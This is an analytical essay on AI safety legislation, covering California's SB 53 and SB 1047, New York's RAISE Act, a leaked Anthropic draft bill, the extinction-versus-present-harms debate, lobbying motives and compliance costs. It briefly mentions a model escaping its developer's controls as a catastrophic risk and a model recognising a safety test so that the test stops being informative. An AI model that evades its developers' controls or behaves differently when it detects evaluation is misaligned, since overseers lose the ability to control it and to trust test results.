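The exemptions are better evidence because they show who would pay. For a company at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, the hypothetical $5 million compliance cost would be 1% of revenue, and smaller companies are exempt from most of the duties. The law does not ban open-weight models, and the European Union's AI Act exempts some of them from paperwork. SB 1047 was harder on open-weight developers because it imposed a duty of care over modified copies, but Meta, a large company, had the most to lose from it among American companies.

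An exemption based on a fixed number of operations can shrink over time, though, because computing gets cheaper and the threshold will catch more companies each year unless legislators raise it. A revenue test gives small companies some lasting protection if the costly duties apply only to companies above the revenue threshold.

### The bill that Anthropic wrote

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal safety bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. The company confirmed the draft was its own, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft shows what Anthropic wants more directly than the company's positions on other people's bills do.

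In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He had a point about the threshold. Rijo (2026) explains in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Depending on how a regulator read that, a start-up that adapted a large downloaded model might exceed the threshold. But the draft also has two tiers and a $500 million revenue test, and Rijo describes the main duties as falling on the biggest labs.

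Safety advocates made nearly the opposite complaint. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's controls. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that this was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. He thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

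Sacks and Hashim could both be right, because a law that requires little of Anthropic and a good deal of its smaller competitors is what the theory of regulatory capture predicts. The testing arrangements deserve the same suspicion. The draft lets labs pay the outside evaluators who assess them, so long as the payment does not depend on the results. An evaluator who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis.

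Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language at policymakers' request, and left out some things the company would like in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this reply and finds it inadequate because the first draft a company offers tends to set the terms for later bargaining. Anthropic then said it would revise the bill, as reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

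People on both the left and the right fear regulatory capture, but that fear does not always lead them to the same policy. In the left-leaning New Republic, Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) called Trump a fool for thinking that AI needed no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. On the right, The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) featured the accusation that the companies wanted antitrust law suspended so that they could form a cartel. That worry applies especially to proposals for the labs to slow down together, because an agreement among competitors to release less powerful products could protect their profits as well as make the world safer.

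### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru object to extinction warnings for a different reason. They think AI companies do serious harm now, through biased decisions, surveillance, and the exploitation of workers and of other people's writing. They argue that speculation about machines taking over distracts from these harms, flatters the companies by making their products sound immensely powerful, and shifts blame from the people who build and use a system to the system itself. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature made a similar argument. *Big bang, low bar* quotes it as urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

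Bender and Gebru want stricter rules for AI companies, so they are awkward allies for people who oppose regulation. If their complaint is right, people who hear warnings about extinction from AI will care less about bias or job loss. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this prediction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

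The researchers ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

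The extinction headlines did make people more worried about extinction, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed people's ratings of immediate harms. If the critics were right, these changes would be negative. The adjusted p-value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they rule out chance.

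| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
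| Their impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes is negative. It is not trivial, and it barely missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said more carefully that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

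Her caution is wise, because the experiments measured worry right after participants had read a few headlines. Bender and Gebru are at least as concerned with who gets research grants, newspaper space and legislators' time, which are more limited than worry. A senator can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software but have time to write only one bill. California's legislature passed both SB 1047 and bills on election deepfakes in the same session, but one busy state is weak evidence. To settle the question, researchers would need to track budgets and legislative calendars before and after a surge of concern about extinction.

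### September 2026

One surge of warnings began on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned, explaining on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed in his job, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" (Constantin, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, 2026). That same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work and hoped others would do the same (Business Standard, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026).

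When reporters asked President Trump on September 10 whether he had any concerns about human extinction, he said he had none and that his concern was losing to China. Three days later, during a visit to Ireland, he blamed exaggerated concerns about AI on "very negative forces" (CNA, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*, 2026).

In a string of Truth Social posts on September 14, Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and likened them to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He asked in one post when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson supported him, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026).

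Later that day Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was speaking at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles when Trump rang him. Huang put the call on speaker. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told the audience, calling the whole thing a hoax. Huang was milder. He praised Coxon's "great courage" and said companies that felt out of control should pause or pace their work, but he called predictions of the end of the world "not grounded in science". Nvidia has an enormous stake in AI's success, as Scribner (2026) notes in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*.

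*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks, a host of the All-In podcast, blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his co-hosts suggested that the reaction to Coxon's resignation was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming elections and the growing threat from open-source AI. Sacks told CBS News that the concern was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In November, Trump said again that the risks were exaggerated and controllable, according to *Трамп заявил, что риски ИИ преувеличены и их можно контролировать* (2026), from the Russian state agency РИА Новости.

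Trump's question about industry leaders is hard to reconcile with Sacks's charge of capture. If strong regulation would bankrupt the AI companies, executives who ask for it are acting against their own interests, which is a reason to believe them. But if they expect to profit from regulation, it will not bankrupt them. The two are compatible if the executives call for strong rules in public while working for weak ones in private. Anthropic's draft bill makes this more plausible than it was before October.

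### Who pays for the warnings, and for the reassurance

AI safety groups are well funded, and much of the evidence is public. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has been the field's largest funder for years and lists its grants online. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype and who also funds safety groups. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI.

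These links are a good reason to ask who paid for a report or a campaign. They show that the advocacy is organised, as most effective advocacy is, and that some of its funders stood to gain from Anthropic's growth. Showing that it is a psyop would take further evidence, such as proof that someone planned Coxon's resignation or paid people to express fears they did not have, and Sacks has not produced any. The timing also fits poorly with an election plot, since leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement in May 2023 comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and more than 1,000 employees of AI labs called for pacing in July 2026.

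Sacks's critics have made a similar accusation against his side. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected over 10,000 posts on X from dozens of accounts that attacked safety advocates, and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do good by careful reasoning, and many safety researchers and funders have ties to it. Each line of attack spiked just after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast or political groups that the AI industry funds.

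Johnston sympathises with the safety groups, though he grants that they too are well funded and deserve scrutiny. His data show that people with a financial interest did much of the posting, but not that anyone coordinated it, since spontaneous annoyance could also produce a sudden spike after a famous resignation. He chose the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his sample can't be used to estimate what share of all sceptics have industry ties. He also found active critics with no known ties, including a few on the left who regard safety fears as industry hype. The same method, applied to posts that supported Coxon, might turn up just as many people on the payroll of safety groups.

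Many of the people offering reassurance have as much at stake as the people giving warnings. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, describes Sacks as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who steers policy to the industry's benefit. Huang has suggested that alarm about AI and cybersecurity helps the security industry win business. The same reasoning suggests that reassurance helps his own company, Nvidia, which sells more chips if AI development doesn't slow down.

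### How much a motive should count

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. She believes that an AI company's chief executive would warn about it 80% of the time if it were real, and 60% of the time if it were not, because warnings attract attention and favourable laws. When the executive does give a warning, her estimate should rise only to about 13%:

0.10 × 0.80 ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.13

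If she decides that the executive would be equally likely to give the warning whether or not the danger was real, her estimate should stay at 10%. It should fall only if the executive is more likely to warn about false dangers than real ones, and a profit motive alone does not imply that. Showing that someone has a motive can make their warning worthless as evidence, but it is not a reason to think the danger is less likely. Likewise, if Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, would call the danger unscientific whether or not it was real, his saying so should not change anyone's mind.

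Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Coxon gave up his job, and Hubinger said that a technology his employer sells might kill everyone. Huang also spoke against his interests when he said that some companies might need to pause. But sincere people can still be wrong. Anthropic attracts people who already fear AI, so agreement between two of its researchers is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers. The researchers may also share mistaken assumptions.

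Sacks's position has a practical difficulty. He says it is up to developers to make sure their technology is safe, but he also accuses one of the leading developers of spreading fear for commercial gain. A company that would mislead the public about danger for profit might also mislead it about safety if that were more profitable. Anyone who trusts neither Anthropic nor Nvidia therefore has good reason to want testing by someone neither company pays.

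## The case from cost, and what the rules actually cost

Independent testing, lawyers, security staff and weeks of delay all cost money. A person can believe that AI might escape human control, trust the people who say so, and still oppose a safety law because they think it would cost more than the added safety is worth. Testing this objection takes good numbers, and there are fewer of them than either side's confidence suggests.

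### Who pays, and for what

The first costs fall on frontier developers, which need people to write the safety framework, assess risks, watch for reportable incidents and deal with the state. Where a law requires outside testing or an audit, they also pay the evaluators, and their engineers must prepare models and documents. They take on legal risk too. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for the final vote, reproduces a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". They wanted at least 60 days to correct a mistake before the state could punish it. The $1 million is a maximum, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, but a cautious company plans for it.

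The trade groups also warned that anyone who hacked the California agency that stores developers' summaries of their internal risks might learn where the developers are weak. According to the New York State Senate's text, New York's law exempts such reports from public-records requests and requires the regulator to restrict access to them, but neither rule would stop a skilled hacker.

Open-weight developers worry more about what other people do with their models. Before New York amended the RAISE Act, the AI Alliance, a coalition founded by IBM and Meta, argued that the bill would make large developers liable for harm others caused by using or modifying their open models, and that these developers would stop releasing such models. In a separate statement, it predicted "a de facto ban" on large open models in New York. The amended law is much milder, since it gives private citizens no right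 to sue over violations and leaves a developer free to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

Start-ups that build on other companies' models rarely train anything near the legal thresholds, so the laws mostly affect them indirectly. They are worse off if model prices rise, new models arrive late, or a free model they depended on disappears.

Customers' losses are the hardest to see. If a rule delays a model that would have helped a hospital catch more cancers, the patients who would have benefited never find out. Regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because they face public anger if they approve something dangerous but usually don't if they delay something useful. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter against the original RAISE Act, argued that the bill's supporters had to show benefits greater than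 "the costs of compliance and foregone innovation" and had not done so.

Delay can cost a developer far more than paperwork. If a company earns $10 billion a year and expects a new model to raise its revenue by a fifth, a three-month wait postpones $500 million of sales. A compliance team of ten people at $500,000 each, including overheads, costs $5 million a year. A short law that delays the release could therefore cost this company a hundred times as much as a long law that requires only paperwork. The comparison is rough, because some customers would buy later, and a rival held up by the same rule could not take the sales during the wait.

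### What a regulator cannot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic reason to expect regulators to get such things wrong. In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, he argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it is local and soon out of date. One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers would otherwise sail half empty. No central office could collect all this knowledge in time, but prices let people act on it anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

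An engineer may know that a safety test stopped being informative last month because the newest model recognises it. A legislator who wrote that test into law two years ago does not know this, and the engineer must keep running it. Amodei, who wants binding regulation, accepts what he calls "the Hayekian point". He writes that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated economic tradeoffs, so regulation is often both ineffective and burdensome.

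Hayek's argument has limits here. Prices carry information only about costs that somebody pays, so a model's price will not reflect the harm it could do if it escaped to people who never bought anything from its developer. Hayek himself wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a ban on certain poisonous substances was fully compatible with competition. The most relevant knowledge about frontier models is also concentrated in a handful of companies rather than scattered among millions of people, and a law can require those companies to share some of it. SB 53 fits Hayek's argument rather well, because it leaves the safety framework to the developer, who knows the model best.

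The Collingridge dilemma, which the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that people can easily change the course of a new technology but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could have planned around the car fairly cheaply, but hardly anyone foresaw traffic jams and smog. By 1960 the problems were obvious, but suburbs had already been built around the car.

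Opponents of early regulation tend to quote the first half of the dilemma, while advocates quote the second. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. For an AI law, this might mean an expiry date, or a threshold that an agency can update without a new vote. SB 53 partly follows this advice. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and may recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. A more flexible law would have a drawback, since companies find it harder to plan around rules that an agency can rewrite.

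### How a safety rule becomes theatre

A regulator can much more easily check that a 200-page document exists than whether it made a model safer. Companies respond to whatever the regulator can check. Their lawyers write documents that are easy to defend, and their engineers run the required tests before the useful ones. This doesn't require cynicism, because a busy team with a legal deadline will do the compulsory work first.

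Amodei describes this happening at Anthropic under its voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. When the company sets itself rigid requirements for future models, he writes, those that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. For the illustrative $5 million team, that would leave $250,000 a year for work that matters. A company that notices the problem can rewrite a voluntary policy more easily than legislators can rewrite a law.

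The 95% figure is Amodei's impression rather than a measurement, and he runs a company that would have to comply. But the essay it comes from calls for stricter rules than any American state has passed, so it is hard to dismiss the figure as an excuse for avoiding regulation. He made a similar argument earlier in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he warned that rules often backfire, especially for technologies that change quickly, and said they should "impose the least burden necessary to get the job done". He also acknowledged that companies that don't want to comply because they doubt the risks might turn out to be right.

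One way to tell a useful test from theatre is to ask what would happen if the model failed it. The test improves safety somewhat if a failure would delay the release, change the model or alert somebody who can act, but very little if the company would file the result and release the same model on the same day. Under SB 53, what happens after a bad result depends largely on what the company promised in its own framework, so the law could produce theatre at one company and real precautions at another. Publishing a framework helps a little even when it is weak, because outsiders can read it and complain.

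### A fixed cost, with and without an exemption

Fixed compliance costs are hardest on small companies, as the earlier example of a $5 million cost showed. The table extends that example to companies near SB 53's revenue threshold and adds an exemption for those with revenue of $500 million or less. All its figures are illustrative.

| Yearly revenue | Cost if every company pays $5 million | Cost with the exemption |
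|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.05% of revenue | 0.05% |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $400 million | 1.25% | 0% |
| $20 million | 25% | 0% |

The exemption removes almost all of the unfairness in this example. It does make a company's compliance costs jump by 1% of revenue at the $500 million line, but few companies would stop growing to avoid that. A small company above the computing threshold must still publish a short report. If that took $50,000 of staff time, it would cost the $20 million company 0.25% of its revenue.

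Start-ups that only buy access to models would pay little more. If the $10 billion company passed its whole compliance bill on to customers, its prices would rise by 0.05%, and a start-up that spends $4 million a year on that company's models would pay another $2,000 a year.

Few small companies could cross the computing threshold anyway. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier version of the bill, cites expert estimates that a training run of that size costs "in the high tens of millions of dollars". A company with $20 million in revenue could afford one only with investors' money, but some start-ups can raise enough. Safe Superintelligence, founded by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, raised billions of dollars before it sold anything. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to what a young AI company can afford or how dangerous its models are.

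The trade groups made this last point against SB 53, arguing that the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with a powerful model. California's own expert working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size. So some opponents complain that safety laws crush small developers, while others complain that SB 53 leaves them out. Both complaints are reasonable, but a legislator can't fully satisfy both, because the costs of complying are harder for a small developer to bear than for Google.

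### What the state of California expects to spend

The official analyses of SB 53 mostly cover the government's costs. Before the final vote, legislative staff estimated what each agency might need. The governor's 2026–27 budget later proposed actual amounts. These appear in the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) and, for the Department of Technology, in an April agenda from the same committee (2026).

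| Agency | Estimate before the vote | Proposed for 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports | Perhaps low millions of dollars a year | $618,000 and two positions |
| Department of Justice, which enforces the law | At least low hundreds of thousands of dollars if it hires staff | $2.2 million and eight positions |
| Department of Technology, which reviews the definitions | Possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars a year | One position, plus $360,000 once |

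These requests total about $3.2 million plus one manager's salary, or roughly eight cents per Californian. They do not include the public computing project that the same law created, which the state's Government Operations Agency expected to cost $2.5 million just to plan. That project gives researchers computing power and has little to do with the cost of regulation.

Such estimates are unreliable even for a small programme. In the table, one agency asked for less than the staff had expected and another for much more. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recorded in August 2025 that the Department of Justice wanted eight staff and about $2 million a year. At that stage the bill required the department to receive the incident reports and summaries of independent audits. The legislature then gave the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services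 and dropped the audits, yet the department still asked for eight positions and slightly more money. It may have underestimated the work of enforcement at first, but a critic of government would expect this outcome, because agencies estimate their own needs and rarely ask for less after their duties shrink.

New York makes large developers pay for the office that oversees them, but the law sets no budget for it. If the office cost as much as California's agencies want, and six developers split the bill equally, each would pay about $530,000 a year. The registration New York requires is mainly a statement about a developer's owners and contacts. The penalty for failing to file it is $1,000 a day, which is little deterrent to a company of this size.

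### What companies might spend

Nobody could work out a developer's costs from these budgets. No frontier developer appears to have published what SB 53 costs it either, although the law has been in force since January 2026. The best available evidence is Anthropic's letter supporting the bill, which the California Legislature analysis quotes. Anthropic wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow".

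If that is true, the law's additional cost is much smaller than the total cost of the work it requires. Suppose a developer already spends $50 million a year on safety testing, and the law adds $1 million of reporting. The law costs $1 million, though the company could truthfully say it spends $51 million on complying. Anthropic also wrote that, without the law, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes. For a company that would otherwise have cut its testing by $20 million, the law costs $21 million, of which $20 million pays for the testing advocates wanted from the law.

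Europe has more published estimates, but nearly all of them cover what the AI Act calls "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The best-known estimates date from 2021, before legislators added the duties for general-purpose models. Most of these are based on a study that the European Commission paid for and the think tank CEPS wrote with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. DataGuidance's *EU* notice reported the study's headline figure, that compliance would cost 17% of total AI investment.

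In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller used the Commission's own work to predict that the Act would also cut AI investment by almost 20%, and that a small or medium-sized business using one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. He wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, which is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund.

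CEPS (2021) objected to the €400,000 figure. It had estimated that a company would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting up a quality management system (documented procedures for checking a product throughout its life) and €71,400 a year maintaining it. The highest set-up figure plus one year's maintenance is €401,400, so Mueller's number looks like the worst case for the first year. A company that already has such a system would pay much less. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left the system out of their own estimate for this reason and said that including it would be "misleading".

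The €31 billion figure depends even more on how much AI counts as high-risk. If a tenth of all spending on AI goes to high-risk systems and compliance adds 17% to that tenth, the cost is 1.7% of all AI spending. If half is high-risk, the cost is 8.5%. Mueller agreed that the debate depended on this fraction, which nobody could know while politicians were still negotiating the definition of high-risk.

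*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a Parliament Magazine article critical of the Act, cites a yearly cost of €300,000, about two thirds of it for certification. The figure comes from a 2025 study by the German AI Association, an industry group. That would be a serious expense for a firm of 20 people but trivial for OpenAI.

American estimates have a similar problem. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, examined the official assessment of a California rule on automated decisions. Officials assumed that programmers would need 240 to 360 hours at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year. They said the estimates came partly from their "own understanding" of how the rule would change companies' work. The dollar figures are less precise than they look because they come from multiplying a guess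 about hours by an exact wage.

At the same institute, Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, asked four language models to estimate the cost of AB 1018, a separate bill on automated decisions. Their estimates ranged from $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. This is an easy way to get a first guess, but models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes, and their estimates are weaker evidence than four companies' accounts. Neither of these American figures applies to frontier laws, which affect far fewer companies and require quite different work.

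### Whether early estimates run too high

Nobody has measured the cost of frontier laws, but researchers have checked cost estimates for other regulations. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, economists at Resources for the Future, compared advance estimates of direct costs with later estimates of the actual costs for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety. The advance estimates of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only three.

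Findings like this are weaker evidence that industry always exaggerates than advocates often suggest. When the three economists compared costs per unit, such as the cost of removing one ton of a pollutant, the government's estimates for ordinary rules were too low about as often as they were too high. Total costs were lower than estimated largely because the rules achieved less than planned. Some companies did not comply, and some of the pollution that officials expected to remove had never existed. The benefits were probably smaller than promised too.

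The same thing could easily happen with SB 53. If developers write undemanding frameworks, the law will cost less than its opponents feared but will also be less useful than its supporters hoped, so low costs alone would not show that it had worked.

The economists found that unit costs were consistently lower than expected for rules that gave companies a financial incentive and let them choose how to respond, such as tradable pollution permits, partly because companies invented cheaper methods. That supports laws that set a goal and let the developer choose the method. AI companies may be unusually good at cutting the cost of complying, because their own models can already draft reports and run many of the tests.

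The study could include only rules that somebody had gone back to examine, so its 28 rules were not a random sample. It covered direct costs, such as equipment and labour. It provides very little evidence about products that companies never launched, the loss that most worries opponents of AI regulation.

### The apps that never appeared

The best-known evidence on unlaunched products comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following months. Using an economic model of the app market, they estimated that in the long run the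 law reduced both the use of apps and the benefit people got from them by about a third.

Many of the apps that left had few users, so losing them did little harm by itself. The larger loss came from new apps that were never launched. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so if they launch half as many, they also launch fewer of the rare ones that millions of people would have loved. This argument fits Hayek's thinking, since nobody, in government or outside it, could have named the lost successes beforehand.

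The size of the effect is uncertain because the law affected nearly the whole store at once, which makes it hard to separate its effects from other changes Google made in the same period. The estimate of users' losses also depends on the economic model's assumptions, and the researchers did not try to measure users' privacy gains.

The comparison between GDPR and frontier AI laws is even weaker. GDPR covers almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, including a student who writes an app, and its fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. SB 53 puts most of its duties on perhaps half a dozen very large companies, so it can't halve the number of new AI products by burdening small developers with paperwork.

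The study is more relevant to laws with a low threshold and no exemption, or with a duty of care over modified copies of open models. Thousands of small teams experiment with downloaded models, much as app developers experimented before 2018. If Meta or another large company stopped releasing its models because of legal risk, those teams would lose their source of models even if the law didn't mention them. This was the AI Alliance's main argument, and the app study makes it more believable as a warning about SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act than about the laws that passed.

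### Costs that come only with approval

A transparency law and a rule that requires approval before release share some costs, but the most expensive ones come only with approval.

| Cost | Transparency law such as SB 53 | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and legal advice | Yes | Yes, probably more |
| Outside testing | Only if the developer chooses it | Yes, for every covered model |
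| Fines | For missing or misleading documents, or for breaking its own framework | Also for releasing without approval |
| Waiting for a decision | No | Yes |
| Losing a product altogether | Only if the developer decides to withhold it | Yes, if the government refuses |
| Favouritism in decisions about releases | Little opportunity | A serious concern |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law concentrates on duties at release, when a developer can publish its report on the same day as its model. Illinois's requirements are slightly heavier, since its yearly audit takes money and staff time, but the audit does not delay any release. Liability for modified copies is harder to classify. A legislature could impose it without requiring anyone's approval, as SB 1047 nearly did.

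Drugs have the longest history of regulatory approval. In 1962 Congress began requiring drug companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half, and argued that patients had lost more from missing out on new drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. Later researchers disputed how much of the fall the law had caused. Amodei says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process today, and wants to shorten that time for drugs that AI helps to discover. An eight-year wait would make no sense for AI models, which companies replace every few months.

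Amodei's own proposal, modelled on aviation, calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. It also lets private evaluators do the testing under government inspection, which might shorten the wait. Much would depend on details such as deadlines. If the regulator had 30 days to object and silence counted as approval, developers could plan their releases, but an overworked regulator would approve dangerous models by default. California's Office of Emergency Services asked for two positions to run a system for receiving reports. An agency that had to judge every frontier model before its release would need many more people, with skills that AI companies pay very highly for, and models would wait whenever it was short of staff.

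## The case from competition with China and for one national rule

A company that waits three months for permission to release a model loses three months of sales, and many opponents of regulation think the country could lose much more because Chinese developers would keep working during the wait. Falling behind China is Trump's main stated worry about AI, and Republicans who support some federal rules share it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wants "one federal rulebook for AI", partly so that the United States wins the global race, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Representative Jay Obernolte of California, who sponsors the leading House bill, said it would keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*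 (2026).

The argument is strongest if AI will determine which countries win wars and dominate the world economy. Congress can make American companies publish safety frameworks, but it has little power over Chinese developers. If a law slows only American companies, the world may get the same dangerous technology slightly later from China, whose government respects individual freedom less. This conclusion holds only if the American lead is small, the rules would slow American developers, and China would not restrain itself.

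### Whether safety rules would cost America its lead

The American lead does look short. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that roughly matched one OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Sacks said American companies had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which they would hardly have done if it were years behind. But released models may understate the American lead, because developers use new models internally before selling them. The lead also depends on computing power, and Washington has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022.

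How much a rule would shorten the American lead over China depends on whether it delays releases or research. Suppose the lead is six months. A rule that holds back every release by 30 days cuts the lead in released models to about five months, but it shrinks no further because research continues during each wait. A rule that slows research by 5% loses about 18 days of progress every year. If China kept up the pace the Americans would otherwise have had, the lead would be gone in ten years. A reporting duty that occupies a few lawyers would do very little to delay releases or slow research.

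Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the House bill with Obernolte, thinks experience has already refuted the China argument. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) points out that California's frontier law, SB 53, has been in force since January and that the state is still home to many of the world's top AI companies. This is decent evidence that a transparency law does no obvious damage, but weak evidence about anything stricter, because SB 53 mostly requires what the leading companies said they already did, and a year is too short to see a gradual loss of competitiveness.

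The Trump administration has put security ahead of competition with China at least once. On June 12, 2026, it used export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), this meant in practice withdrawing the model from the public altogether. The decision held back a leading American model more abruptly than any state safety law has done. American developers may therefore face delays even if Congress passes nothing.

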